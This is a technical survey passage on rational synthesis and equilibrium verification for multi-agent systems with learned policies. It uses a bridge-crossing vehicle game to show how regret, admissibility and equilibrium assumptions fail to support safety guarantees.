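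Win-or-lose payoffs are another simplification. An agent that can't achieve its goal gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one strategy over another, and any behaviour from it is consistent with equilibrium. Kupferman and colleagues also solved a version in which each combination of satisfied formulas earns an integer reward. Multiplying the bridge payoffs by four makes them integers, so they fit this version.

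A non-cooperative solution allows runs in which φ₀ fails, provided that each of them involves irrational play. *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) gives an example with three agents in which the system fails whenever Agent 1 plays action *b*. Agent 1 would do better by playing *a*, so no equilibrium includes *b*, and the system's strategy counts as a solution. If Agent 1 were a neural network that played *b* one time in fifty, the system would fail that often.

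The guarantee also depends on the kind of equilibrium. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If the first player demands everything and the second rejects every offer, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by changing strategy alone. But the second player's threat to reject every offer is not credible, because rejecting a positive offer means giving up money. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including those the strategies never produce.

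Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so assuming subgame perfection means φ₀ has to hold in fewer cases, and a proof is easier to find. But it is harder for a network to belong to the corresponding set C, because subgame perfection requires exact rationality in situations that never arise when everyone plays well, and a trained network has had the least training in those situations.

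### The cost of computing a solution

Fisman and colleagues proved that cooperative rational synthesis from temporal-logic formulas takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Ordinary synthesis is just as hard, and is the special case with one counterpart whose only goal is to make φ₀ fail. Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues (2024) note in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* that the non-cooperative form has the same complexity for Nash equilibria, although the original method took triply exponential time. They also give a doubly exponential algorithm for subgame-perfect equilibria.

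Simple goals require much less computation. If each agent wants only to reach a target state, or only to avoid a bad state, Condurache and colleagues can solve the non-cooperative Nash version in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle when an ego system with simple goals meets one or two counterparts.

These results assume that every agent sees the whole state of the game. If agents have different partial views, the problem is undecidable in general. Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information*, proved that it becomes decidable if the agents form a hierarchy in which each sees at least as much as the next. For the non-cooperative form, the environment must also be at least as well informed as the system. Vehicles at opposite ends of a road don't form such a hierarchy, because each sees things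 that the other can't. A designer can instead treat the counterparts as if they saw everything, but a network that sees only its own surroundings may be unable to play the rational response that the proof relies on.

### Which premises learned policies break

A guarantee from rational synthesis rests on up to three premises about the counterparts:

- **Known goals.** The formulas or rewards in the model are the ones that the counterparts actually pursue.
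- **Equilibrium play.** Each counterpart plays an exact best response to the ego system's strategy and to the other counterparts' strategies.
- **The proposed equilibrium.** Among all the equilibria, the counterparts play the one that the designer proposed. Only the cooperative form needs this premise.

A policy that pursues a different objective from the one in the proof violates the assumption that the other agents' goals are known. The vehicle whose designers gave it a reward of 0.6 for a crash is perfectly rational, but the proof assumes a game with different rewards. More training would not help, because it would only make the vehicle better at maximizing the rewards it was given.

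The cooperative guarantee depends on agents following the proposed equilibrium, so it fails when they follow conventions learned with other partners instead. The non-cooperative form requires only that the agents play some equilibrium, which is enough if A and B learned their convention together. If they were trained separately, each may have learned to go first. When both go, their strategies are not an equilibrium, so the non-cooperative guarantee fails too.

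The assumption of equilibrium play can fail in situations a learned policy was not trained on, and a synthesised ego strategy may create such a situation. Suppose Agent 1 in the file-sharing network is a learned policy whose training partners uploaded at every step, whatever it did, so it never needed to upload. When it meets tit for tat, it may download once and then wait forever for its partner to upload again. Tit for tat rewards uploading, but this gets the policy to upload only if it is still learning or has met similar partners before.

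Residual errors also violate the assumption of equilibrium play, but how much this matters depends on the property. If Agent 1 forgets to upload in 2% of steps, independently, it still uploads infinitely often with probability 1, so tit for tat still achieves Agent 0's goal. The same holds for any fixed positive chance of uploading at each step. The goal tolerates errors because it is a liveness property, but this also makes it a weak guarantee in practice, since one successful download every million steps would satisfy it. By contrast, a single error can violate a safety property. More generally, Fisman and colleagues say of Nash equilibria that "nothing is guaranteed" if another player deviates.

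A designer can partly remedy this by giving the system a second formula that must hold in every environment, whether or not the other agents are rational. In the repeated bridge game, the ego vehicle could wait until the other has crossed and then cross itself, so no counterpart can make it crash. A rational counterpart goes, because going earns it 1 and yielding earns 0.25, so the ego vehicle eventually crosses too. A counterpart that goes in only 98% of rounds causes a short delay at worst. The drawbacks are that the ego vehicle earns 0.5 instead of 1 by crossing second, and that it would still be stuck if the counterpart had learned always to yield. This division of the specification seems a sensible default with learned counterparts, because the property that a single error can violate, here crash avoidance, no longer depends on anyone's rationality.

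### Assuming only that agents avoid dominated strategies

The exactness of equilibrium can also produce very fragile systems. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur, 2015) describes a scheduler that serves two tasks, one at a time. It must serve task 1 within three rounds of a request and task 2 exactly three rounds after a request. The environment must keep requesting both tasks forever, without repeating a request before the scheduler has served it. Neither side has a winning strategy, because the scheduler could refuse to serve either task and the environment could request both constantly.

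One solution to both forms of rational synthesis is for the two sides to repeat a fixed sequence of requests and services. If the environment departs from the sequence, the scheduler never serves another task. The environment then can't achieve its own goal, so its only rational choice is to follow the sequence exactly. If a network with a 2% error rate issued the requests, there would be a 98% chance that the scheduler stopped serving tasks within 200 requests.

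Brenguier and colleagues instead assume that rational agents avoid dominated strategies, because an agent playing one could switch to a strategy that never does worse and sometimes does better. One strategy *dominates* another if it achieves the agent's goal against every behaviour of the other agents that the second strategy succeeds against, and against at least one more. With numerical payoffs, it must never yield less and must sometimes yield more. A strategy that no other strategy dominates is *admissible*.

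*Assume-admissible synthesis* looks for a strategy for each agent that is admissible and achieves the agent's goal against all admissible strategies of the others. The paper's first theorem is that if every agent plays such a strategy, every agent achieves its goal. This is because each agent then faces only admissible strategies, and its own strategy succeeds against all of those. The theorem depends on each agent's own strategy being admissible, since otherwise an agent could rely on the others to avoid dominated strategies while playing one itself. In one of the paper's examples, both agents fail when this requirement is dropped.

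In the scheduler example, the environment's admissible strategies are exactly those that keep making requests and never repeat one too early. The scheduler can succeed against all of them with a simple rule. If both requests arrive together, it serves task 1 immediately and task 2 when it is due. Otherwise, it serves each task three rounds after the request. A request at an unexpected moment no longer does any harm unless it is a forbidden repeat.

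### Combining solutions

In assume-admissible synthesis, each agent has its own set of strategies that meet the rule, and any combination of one strategy from each set is a solution. Brenguier and colleagues call such a set of profiles *rectangular*. They also prove that if some agents switch to arbitrary admissible strategies, all the remaining agents still achieve their goals. Neither form of rational synthesis has this property for Nash or subgame-perfect equilibria. In the bridge game, one vehicle plays "go" in one equilibrium and the other plays "go" in another, but they crash if both play "go".

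This removes the problem of incompatible conventions, because agents no longer have to coordinate on one profile. However, solutions exist less often. An assume-admissible solution exists whenever every agent has a winning strategy, but some games with good equilibria have no such solution. Applying the rule takes polynomial time if each agent's goal is to visit certain states infinitely often, and polynomial memory for a much broader class of goals.

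Admissibility is also easier to apply to a single network than equilibrium is, because dominance depends only on the rules of the game and the agent's own goal, while equilibrium also depends on everyone else's strategy. In games where the agents take turns, Brenguier and colleagues assign each state one of three values for each agent, depending on whether the agent can force success alone, can succeed only with help, or can't succeed at all. An admissible strategy never moves to a state with a lower value for the agent. An engineer could test a network's individual actions against this condition.

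The condition is not sufficient, however. An agent that needs another's help must also keep giving the other a chance to provide it. In one of their examples, a player can stay where it is or hand over to the other player. Staying forever is dominated, even though staying once does no harm. The timeouts that Wei and colleagues found show that trained networks can stall in much the same way, but no finite test can confirm that a network would stay forever.

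### Dominated actions at the bridge

In the simultaneous bridge game, neither of the other vehicle's actions is dominated. GO earns it more if the ego vehicle waits (1 against 0.25), and YIELD earns it more if the ego vehicle goes (0.5 against 0). Every counterpart is therefore admissible, so C contains all of them, and the ego vehicle must WAIT to rule out a crash, just as it would without the rationality assumption.

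The result changes if the other vehicle sees the ego vehicle's move before choosing. Answering GO with GO earns the other vehicle 0, while answering GO with YIELD earns it 0.5. A strategy that answers GO with YIELD therefore dominates one that answers GO with GO but is otherwise the same. Against an admissible counterpart, the ego vehicle can go safely and earn 1.

A network that fails to yield 2% of the time breaks this guarantee. Its regret is only 0.01, but dominance does not allow even small losses. The guarantee also still requires known goals. If the other vehicle gets 0.6 for a crash, answering GO with GO is no longer a mistake, because yielding is now the dominated choice.

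An equilibrium strategy can be inadmissible, so admissibility is not simply a weaker requirement than equilibrium play. If the ego vehicle has committed to WAIT, a counterpart that always goes is playing a best response, but its strategy is dominated by one that goes only when the ego vehicle waits. A policy trained only with cautious partners could easily learn to go every time. It would have no regret in training, but it would crash into an ego vehicle that went because it assumed the policy was admissible.

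The usual design of neural networks makes the difficulty worse. In *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017), Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues extended the theory to simultaneous moves and randomised strategies, for goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't. They proved that every agent has an admissible strategy, and that a random choice between actions is admissible only if every action it might produce is admissible and all of these actions are equivalent. The reason is that if the random choice is sure to succeed, each action it might produce must also lead to success, so the agent loses nothing by picking one of them outright.

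Most networks give every available action a positive probability. By this result, such a network plays an inadmissible move whenever any of those actions is dominated, however small that action's probability. Taken literally, the assumption then excludes almost every randomised policy in any game where mistakes are possible. Engineers could set the probabilities of dominated actions to zero, but this requires access to the network and a correct model of its goal. Always taking the most probable action is simpler but doesn't guarantee admissibility, because that action may itself be dominated.

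### Environments that act as a team

Equilibrium and admissibility both treat the counterparts as separate agents. In a *Pareto-rational environment*, the counterparts act as a single agent with several goals. Given the ego system's strategy, they may produce any *Pareto-optimal* run, meaning that no other run possible under that strategy is at least as good for every goal and better for one. The ego system must succeed on all of these runs. This model could describe a fleet of vehicles that one company coordinates.

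If vehicles A and B belong to such a fleet, their Pareto-optimal outcomes at the bridge are those in which exactly one goes, with payoffs of 1 and 0.5. A crash gives both 0 and mutual waiting gives both 0.25, so the assumption rules these out, but it doesn't determine which vehicle goes first. Two policies from separate training runs can still crash or stall, so vehicles shouldn't be treated as a fleet merely because the same company trained them.

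Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, compare Pareto-rational environments with Nash equilibria in games where each agent wants to reach a target at the lowest cost. Checking a given ego strategy is harder for Pareto-rational environments than for Nash equilibria, under standard complexity assumptions. They leave open whether any algorithm solves the non-cooperative synthesis problem for Nash equilibria with two or more counterparts.

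Both assumptions are especially strict when agents have costs. If one vehicle takes a detour that helps nobody, it is not playing a best response and the fleet's run is not Pareto-optimal. The policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained samples its actions, so it would almost never take an exactly optimal route. A proof under either assumption would then not apply to it, even on trips where it drove safely and arrived only a moment late.

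## Verifying properties of equilibria

Rational synthesis builds a new ego system, but often the agents already exist and an engineer wants to know how the whole system will behave if each agent pursues its own goal. *Rational verification* checks a temporal-logic property φ against a game's equilibria. Unlike ordinary model checking, which checks φ on every run the agents could produce, it excludes runs that no equilibrium produces, because at least one agent would have had a reason to act differently.

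Researchers in the field distinguish four questions:

- **Non-emptiness:** does the game have a Nash equilibrium at all?
- **E-Nash:** does φ hold in at least one Nash equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium?
- **Membership:** is a given strategy profile a Nash equilibrium?

A positive answer to A-Nash guarantees the property for a set C that contains every way the counterparts can behave in an equilibrium. A positive answer to E-Nash is much weaker, because it covers only some equilibrium and the agents may play a different one. If a game has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is yes for every property, including "the vehicles crash", so a verifier should check non-emptiness first. Membership is the most relevant question for learned policies, because an engineer who has the networks can check whether the exact profile that training produced is an equilibrium.

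The answers depend on which strategies the verifier allows. In the simultaneous bridge game, "no crash" holds in both pure equilibria, where each vehicle chooses one action with certainty. It fails in the equilibrium where each vehicle goes with probability 0.6, because the vehicles then crash in 36% of meetings. The answer to A-Nash is therefore yes if the verifier allows only deterministic strategies and no if it also allows randomised ones, while the answer to E-Nash is yes in both cases.

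### Finding equilibria through punishment

A strategy specifies an action after every possible history, so an algorithm can't list all the strategy profiles and test them. It can search for runs instead, by using *punishment strategies*. The agents follow an agreed run, and if one departs from it, the others switch to whatever hurts that agent most.

Suppose the two vehicles meet at the bridge forever and each wants a high average payoff. They take turns to go first, except that in every tenth meeting both hold back so that a cyclist can cross. Each vehicle averages 0.70. When both are meant to hold back, either vehicle could get 1 instead of 0.25 by going. To deter this, each threatens to go in every later meeting if the other cheats. The best reply to a vehicle that always goes is to hold back every time, which earns 0.5. Cheating would therefore reduce a vehicle's average from 0.70 to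 at most 0.5, so the arrangement is an equilibrium.

Threats can also support absurd arrangements. If the vehicles instead crash deliberately in every tenth meeting, each averages 0.675, which is still more than 0.5, so the same threat makes this arrangement an equilibrium. "No crash" therefore fails A-Nash in the repeated game, even for deterministic strategies. But training would be very unlikely to produce this equilibrium, so a negative answer to A-Nash is weak evidence that learned policies will misbehave.

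To find out whether a threat would work, an algorithm can solve a zero-sum game between one agent and a team of all the others. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, used this idea in a tool called EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. Each agent in EVE has a temporal-logic goal, which it either achieves or doesn't. The tool works as follows:

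1. It converts each goal into an automaton that tracks the agent's progress, and combines these automata with the game.
2. For each agent, it finds the states from which the others, acting as a team, can make that agent fail. These states are the agent's *punishment region*.
3. It picks a set of agents that will achieve their goals. For each remaining agent, it deletes every state outside that agent's punishment region, and every joint move that the agent could exploit to leave the region by changing its own action.
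4. It searches the rest of the game for a run on which all the chosen agents achieve their goals. For E-Nash, the run must also satisfy φ.

EVE repeats the last two steps for other sets of successful agents until it finds a run or has tried every set. Any run it finds comes from an equilibrium, because the successful agents have nothing to gain by deviating and the other agents can punish any unsuccessful agent that deviates. Gutierrez and colleagues also proved the converse, that every equilibrium in deterministic strategies produces a run of this kind. To answer A-Nash, EVE looks for an equilibrium run that violates φ and answers yes if there is none.

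The running time is polynomial in the number of game states, exponential in the number of agents and doubly exponential in the length of the goals. No algorithm can avoid the doubly exponential growth in general, because non-emptiness, E-Nash and A-Nash are all as hard as ordinary synthesis. Checking membership is easier and, like ordinary model checking, takes only polynomial memory if a small finite-state machine describes each strategy. However, a neural network is not in this form, and converting it to a finite-state machine could produce an enormous table.

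Gutierrez and colleagues tested EVE on a network of servers that must keep exchanging updates. With six servers, the game had 64 states, and EVE took 336 seconds to answer an A-Nash question and 634 seconds for an E-Nash question. With seven servers, it exceeded the two-hour limit on both. Two earlier tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, ran out of time on these questions with five servers.

In another of their examples, which is closer to the bridge, two robots start at different corners of a grid with obstacles, and each must reach the opposite corner. They have to move at every step, so neither can stop to let the other pass. In one layout, no equilibrium gets both robots to their corners without a collision, because only one of them has room to move back and forth while it waits. In another layout, both have room, and a safe equilibrium exists. On seven-by-seven grids with 21 obstacles, EVE took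 an average of 49 seconds to check whether an equilibrium without collisions existed.

EVE assumes that every agent sees the whole state and plays a deterministic strategy, so it would miss the randomised equilibrium of the bridge game.

### Games with chance and randomised strategies

PRISM-games, another model checker, handles games with chance events and allows agents to randomise. It checks properties involving probabilities and expected rewards, such as whether two agents can coordinate so that both achieve their goals with probability 1. For a game with a fixed number of steps, it starts from the last step and works backwards. At each state it finds an equilibrium of the one-shot game, then uses the resulting payoffs as that state's values when it analyses the step before. For games without a fixed end, it approximates the values by repeating the calculation.

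When a state has several equilibria, PRISM-games searches for the one with the highest total payoff. At the bridge, the total is 1.5 for each pure equilibrium and 0.8 for the randomised one, so the tool would select a pure equilibrium and find a crash probability of zero. This is correct for the best equilibria but does not answer A-Nash. The two pure equilibria also tie for best, so even agents that both wanted the highest total would need a convention to choose between them.

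In 2026, researchers extended these methods to *robust verification* of stochastic games, in which the engineer knows the transition probabilities only to within a range. For example, the engineer might know that braking on a wet bridge fails between 1% and 3% of the time. The verifier then uses the worst values in that range. This covers uncertainty about the dynamics but not irrational players, because the method still assumes that the agents play an equilibrium.

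An engineer could treat a counterpart's errors as part of the dynamics, for example by assuming that a vehicle that chooses YIELD goes anyway up to 2% of the time. The result would be sound only if the error rate was at most 2% in every state, including rare ones. An average error rate measured in ordinary traffic doesn't show this.

### Does training reach an equilibrium?

A positive answer to A-Nash applies to learned policies only if training has brought them to an equilibrium. In the bridge game, training often would do so. Suppose each vehicle gradually raises the probability of whichever action currently earns more. Going earns more than holding back when the other vehicle goes less than 60% of the time. If the ego vehicle starts by going 70% of the time and the other vehicle 50%, the ego vehicle will go increasingly often and the other less often, until they reach (GO, YIELD).

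But training could also reach the dangerous equilibrium. Suppose one network controls both vehicles during self-play and nothing in its input distinguishes the two ends of the bridge. Both vehicles then go with the same probability. Training raises this probability when it is below 0.6 and lowers it when it is above, so the network settles at 0.6. It can't learn either pure equilibrium, because these require the two vehicles to behave differently. On real roads, a difference in position or arrival time usually lets the network break the tie.

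In other games, strategies can cycle forever, as when each player of rock-paper-scissors keeps switching to whatever beats the other's latest habit. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some games, every learning rule that determines the players' next strategies from their current ones has starting points from which play never reaches a Nash equilibrium. A similar result holds for ε-Nash equilibria when ε is small, and a randomly chosen game has a positive probability of being affected. A verifier therefore can't take convergence for granted, though the theorem doesn't show that training fails in any particular application.

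Under strong conditions, agents that reason about each other provably converge towards equilibrium play. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to them. If their initial beliefs don't rule out anything the others actually do, the players eventually behave almost as they would in an equilibrium of the repeated game. This requires long interaction with the same partners. A language model that reasons about its record of past meetings might come close to meeting these conditions, but a driving policy that meets each vehicle once can't. The result also covers only what actually happens in play, so players may remain wrong about how the others would respond to a deviation.

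Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a convergence result for Nash-Q, an algorithm that keeps a table with a value for every state and joint action. Like PRISM-games, Nash-Q finds an equilibrium at each state and uses its payoffs to value earlier states, but it learns from experience instead of a known model. The result applies to games with a fixed maximum length that every agent fully observes. In these games, the profile's exploitability tends to zero if the algorithm keeps updating every relevant table entry with suitably shrinking steps, and if a small error in the estimated values doesn't cause a jump in the payoffs of the equilibrium it selects.

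The bridge game violates this last condition. Adalat and colleagues select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but (GO, YIELD) and (WAIT, GO) tie at 1.5. A tiny estimation error can therefore change which one they select, switching the ego vehicle's payoff between 1 and 0.5. If the bridge is one stage of a longer journey, the values of all the earlier stages may keep shifting too.

Nash-Q is also slow. Adalat and colleagues tried it on eight tasks, and it finished only the simplest, a repeated game with two actions per player. It exceeded a 96-hour limit on the others. They note that the learning algorithms they used with neural networks are not guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in general.

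Experiments confirm that ordinary training can end far from equilibrium. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tests an algorithm in which several cars at an intersection learn in parallel, each from its own reward. In each of the four tasks that the algorithm completed, at least one car could have raised its probability of success by changing only its own policy. The car with the most to gain could have raised it by an average of 20 to 51 percentage points, depending on the task. Jothimurugan and colleagues adapted the algorithm from one for cooperative agents, so other methods may do better.

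### Constructing a verified equilibrium

Jothimurugan and colleagues' algorithm, HIGHNASHSEARCH, trains many candidate profiles and then tests whether adding punishments would turn each one into an ε-Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't rely on convergence.

Their main example has four cars at an intersection. A blue car, a green car and an orange car are travelling west, with the blue car in front, and a black car is travelling south. The black car's goal is to cross before the green and orange cars. The blue car's goal is to cross before the black car while staying at least one car length ahead of the green and orange cars. The green and orange cars each have the goal of crossing before the black car. All four must also avoid crashing.

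The cars can't all succeed. The algorithm starts with the candidate profiles that have the highest *social welfare*, which is the average probability of success across the agents. In one candidate, the black car waits and the other three succeed. The algorithm treats those three as a team whose only aim is to stop the black car, and finds that they can't, because the blue car has to leave a gap behind it that the black car can slip into. It therefore rejects this candidate, and eventually accepts one in which only the blue and black cars achieve their goals.

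The algorithm tests the other agents in the same way. It accepts a candidate profile only if no agent would gain more than ε − δ from its best deviation against the strongest punishment. The safety margin δ allows for errors in the algorithm's estimates, since it learns the game's transition probabilities from samples. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if the algorithm returns a profile, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − p. The user chooses ε, δ and p in advance.

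This guarantee assumes that the simulator lets the algorithm return to any state it has already visited and try any joint action from there, as many times as needed. This is possible in a computer simulation but not on a real road. The guarantee therefore applies to the simulated game, and extending it to real traffic would require evidence that the simulator is accurate.

The method also needs many samples, because it explores every state it can reach. In theory, the number needed grows with the cube of the number of states, and also with the number of joint actions, which doubles with each additional car that can either move or stay. In the experiments, the algorithm used 12.6 million simulated steps for each of the two tasks with four cars and 62 million for the task with five. The resulting profiles were very close to equilibrium: in every task, the estimated largest gain from deviating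 was at most 0.01 on average. But these games were much simpler than the driving simulations used to train neural networks, because each car's position was a single whole number.

The answer to the membership question is yes for a profile that HIGHNASHSEARCH has built. This guarantee doesn't cover a car that learned its policy elsewhere, even if the car is perfectly rational, because it may be playing a different equilibrium.

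The punishments are also poorly suited to agents that make mistakes. The agreed policies are deterministic, so any unexpected action counts as a deviation and triggers punishment for the rest of the run. A network that took a wrong action in 2% of steps, independently, would have a 51% chance of triggering punishment within 35 steps. The other cars then ignore their own goals and minimise the deviating car's probability of success. The method allows them to do this by driving into it, because a crash makes it fail. "No crash" may therefore hold throughout the agreed run but fail soon after a single mistake.

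### Testing trained policies for equilibrium

Adalat and colleagues study larger games and train the agents without first estimating the transition probabilities. Each agent has a temporal-logic goal and a required probability of achieving it. An automaton tracks the goal during each episode, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it has succeeded and 0 otherwise. The average reward then equals the agent's probability of success, provided the learning algorithm doesn't discount later rewards.

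After training, Adalat and colleagues look for profitable deviations. They train each agent further in turn, keeping the others fixed, and measure how much its success rate improves. The sum of these improvements over all agents is the *approximate NashConv*. If it exceeds 0.05, they train the whole profile for up to 25% more steps. Finally, they measure each agent's success rate in 1,000 new episodes for each of five training runs, with a statistical interval around the result.

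For each task, the table shows their results for the agent with the highest success rate in an earlier evaluation, and the lowest success rate among the other agents. Required probabilities are in brackets.

| Task | Selected agent | 95% interval | Lowest among the others | Approximate NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, classic, 2 agents | 0.979 (0.1) | 0.936 to 0.993 | 0.020 (0.75) | 0.000 |
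| Pursuit, capture, 2 agents | 1.000 (0.5) | 0.957 to 1.000 | 0.000 (0.3) | 0.000 |
| Pursuit, classic, 3 agents | 0.975 (0.1) | 0.932 to 0.993 | 0.011 (0.5) | 0.008 |
| Pursuit, capture, 3 agents | 0.969 (0.8) | 0.926 to 0.998 | 0.030 (0.05) | 0.002 |
| Coins | 0.503 (0.4) | 0.460 to 0.546 | 0.507 (0.4) | 0.044 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.000 (0.9) | 0.957 to 1.000 | 1.000 (0.9) | 0.000 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.817 (0.8) | 0.774 to 0.860 | 0.001 (0.3) | 0.206 |
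| Territory | 0.923 (0.25) | 0.880 to 0.944 | 0.054 (0.2) | 0.031 |

In seven of the eight tasks, the whole interval for the selected agent lies above the required probability. Coins and Stag Hunt are the only tasks in which every agent meets its requirement. This is not necessarily a failure of the method, because Adalat and colleagues require only one designated agent to succeed, and in several tasks the agents' goals conflict.

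The eighth task, Commons Harvest, is the exception. Four agents compete for apples in a shared field and can zap one another. Each agent's goal is to collect an apple without being zapped. The selected agent did this in 81.7% of episodes on average, but the interval runs from 77.4% to 86.0%, so its true success rate could be below the required 80%. Three of the five training runs passed the test individually.

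The approximate NashConv of 0.206 also suggests that the Commons Harvest profile is not an equilibrium to within the intended tolerance of 0.05. The score sums the improvements available to four agents, so the largest single improvement may be smaller than 0.206. If the measured improvements were exact, the largest would be at least a quarter of the total, or about 0.052, which is only just above the tolerance.

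### Why a search for deviations is not a proof

A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. Finding a profitable deviation shows that a profile is not an equilibrium, but a search that finds none may have missed one, because it tries only some deviations. Adalat and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present their scores as certificates.

Adalat and colleagues' figures include a case where the search seems to have missed a large gain. In the capture task with two agents, a guard tries to catch an intruder. They calculated that the best guard strategy succeeds about 13% of the time even against the best intruder. The trained guard succeeded in less than 0.1% of test episodes, so it could have gained about 0.13 by switching to that strategy. This is more than twice the tolerance, yet the approximate NashConv was 0.000.

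The search continued training with the same algorithm from the guard's existing policy, so it may have got stuck in the same place as the original training, or the network may have been unable to represent the best strategy. The intruder's success rate of 100% depends on facing a weak guard, since the best guard would hold it to at most 87%.

Measurement error adds to the problem. With 32 test episodes per comparison, the error margin on each agent's gain is about 0.52 in a two-agent game, ten times the tolerance. Running about 3,500 episodes would reduce the margin to 0.05 but would provide no information about deviations that the search missed.

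A certificate needs an upper limit on how much an agent could gain from any deviation. If the other agents' policies are fixed and the transition probabilities are known, finding an agent's best response is an ordinary single-agent planning problem. In a small game, an algorithm can solve it exactly by working backwards from the end. HIGHNASHSEARCH can offer a guarantee because it estimates the whole game and then does this kind of calculation. This is impractical for policies that act on camera images or in dense traffic, because there are too many states.

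### Threats that the networks never learned

An equilibrium may depend on how agents would respond to deviations that never happen. Learned policies are likely to be weak here because deviations become rare as training approaches an equilibrium, which leaves the networks few examples to learn from. A network may follow the agreed run perfectly and still fail to punish a vehicle that departs from it.

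Two vehicles' networks might learn to both hold back in every tenth meeting to let a cyclist cross, without ever experiencing a tenth meeting in which one of them goes. If the ego vehicle then starts going in those meetings and the other network doesn't change its behavior, the ego vehicle's average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.775. The profile was therefore never an equilibrium, even though every run in training looked like an equilibrium run. If the ego vehicle's designers later retrain it against the other network, kept frozen, it will probably learn to go in those meetings, which puts the cyclist in danger.

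Watching the two networks drive normally would not reveal this problem. Engineers would have to force deviations in a simulator and check how each network responds. They could also include deviations in training, so that the networks learn to punish them. But this would cover only the deviations that the engineers thought to include or a search found, whereas HIGHNASHSEARCH computes a response for every state of its much smaller games.

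## Why a nearly rational agent can still break a guarantee

A policy with very low regret can still break a safety guarantee quickly, even if training brings it close to equilibrium and engineers can measure its regret exactly. Regret measures how much payoff the policy gives up on average, whereas a safety property depends on whether the policy ever takes a particular action.

### Average regret and regret per action

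In the commitment version of the bridge game, the counterpart discussed earlier yields in 98% of meetings with an ego vehicle that always goes. Its average regret is only 0.01 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, so it plays almost perfectly. The ego vehicle could not do better by waiting, so the profile is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. But if the counterpart's errors are independent, the chance of 100 crossings without a crash is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and over an unlimited run the vehicles crash with probability 1.

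Averaging can hide more than this. Suppose the counterpart meets another vehicle at a bridge in one of every thousand steps and drives perfectly the rest of the time. Its regret per step is 0.00001, yet in 2% of its meetings it still goes when it should yield.

A well-supported ε-equilibrium doesn't allow this averaging, because every action an agent ever plays must be within ε of the best. Going earns the counterpart 0.5 less than yielding, so its policy meets this definition only if ε is at least 0.5. A counterpart that met it for a smaller ε would never go, and the ego vehicle would stay safe. The definition is therefore strong enough for a safety proof, but it is a poor way to measure a network. A counterpart that went every time would also meet it at ε = 0.5, so the measure can't distinguish a 2% crash rate from a 100% one.

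Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, and *Computing Nash Equilibria* gives a conversion in the other direction. If two players have n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, an algorithm can turn any ε²/(8n)-equilibrium into a well-supported ε-equilibrium. With two actions each, a 0.01-equilibrium becomes a well-supported 0.4-equilibrium, since 0.4²/16 = 0.01. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) has a similar result for n players, starting from an ε²/(4n)-equilibrium. But the conversion changes the strategies. At the bridge, it would move the counterpart's 2% from GO to YIELD. An engineer could do this to a network under their own control, but the result gives no assurance about an unmodified network in someone else's vehicle.

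### How small the regret has to be

Low average regret limits how often a counterpart can break a guarantee, provided that breaking it lowers the counterpart's payoff. Suppose every action that violates the property earns the counterpart at least g less than its best action. If it takes such actions with probability p, they contribute at least p × g to its regret. Its regret is at most ε, so p is at most ε/g. Over T rounds, the probability of at least one violation is at most Tε/g, the sum of the bounds for each round, even if the errors are not independent. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) uses similar reasoning in a proof that separates out the probability a nearly optimal player puts on actions with payoffs far below the best.

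At the bridge, ε is 0.01 and g is 0.5, so the bound is 0.02 per meeting. This is exactly the counterpart's error rate, so no better bound is possible from ε and g alone. Over 100 meetings the bound is 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the probability of a crash below 0.001 over 100 meetings, ε would have to be at most 0.001 × 0.5/100 = 0.000005.

This is far below the tolerances researchers use. Adalat and colleagues aimed for 0.05, and the profiles HIGHNASHSEARCH built had estimated deviation gains of up to 0.01. Payoffs in both cases were probabilities of success, so g could be at most 1. Even with g at 1, the same safety target would require an ε of 0.00001, a thousand times smaller than 0.01.

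Training methods are improving, but not on this scale. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that compute exact exploitability in five large games and used them to compare learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Simple, general-purpose methods did at least as well as more elaborate ones designed for such games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* then improved on the simple methods, cutting exploitability by more than 15% in games with tens of millions of distinguishable situations. That helps a game player, but it lowers the bound on violations by only the same proportion.

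In a game with many steps, g has to include an action's later consequences, so it is the long-run value that the counterpart loses by violating the property, assuming the counterpart plays as well as possible afterwards. Qian and colleagues defined the expected rational value risk, which adds up these losses over an episode. If that risk is at most R, the probability of a violation during the episode is at most R/g.

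Raising g is another option. Suppose the law imposed a fine that lowered the other vehicle's payoff for a crash from 0 to −99.5. Then g would be 100, and a regret of 0.01 would allow a crash in at most one meeting in 10,000. However, the counterpart that yields 98% of the time would then have a regret of 2. The fine would help only if the counterpart's designers retrained it to bring its regret back down.

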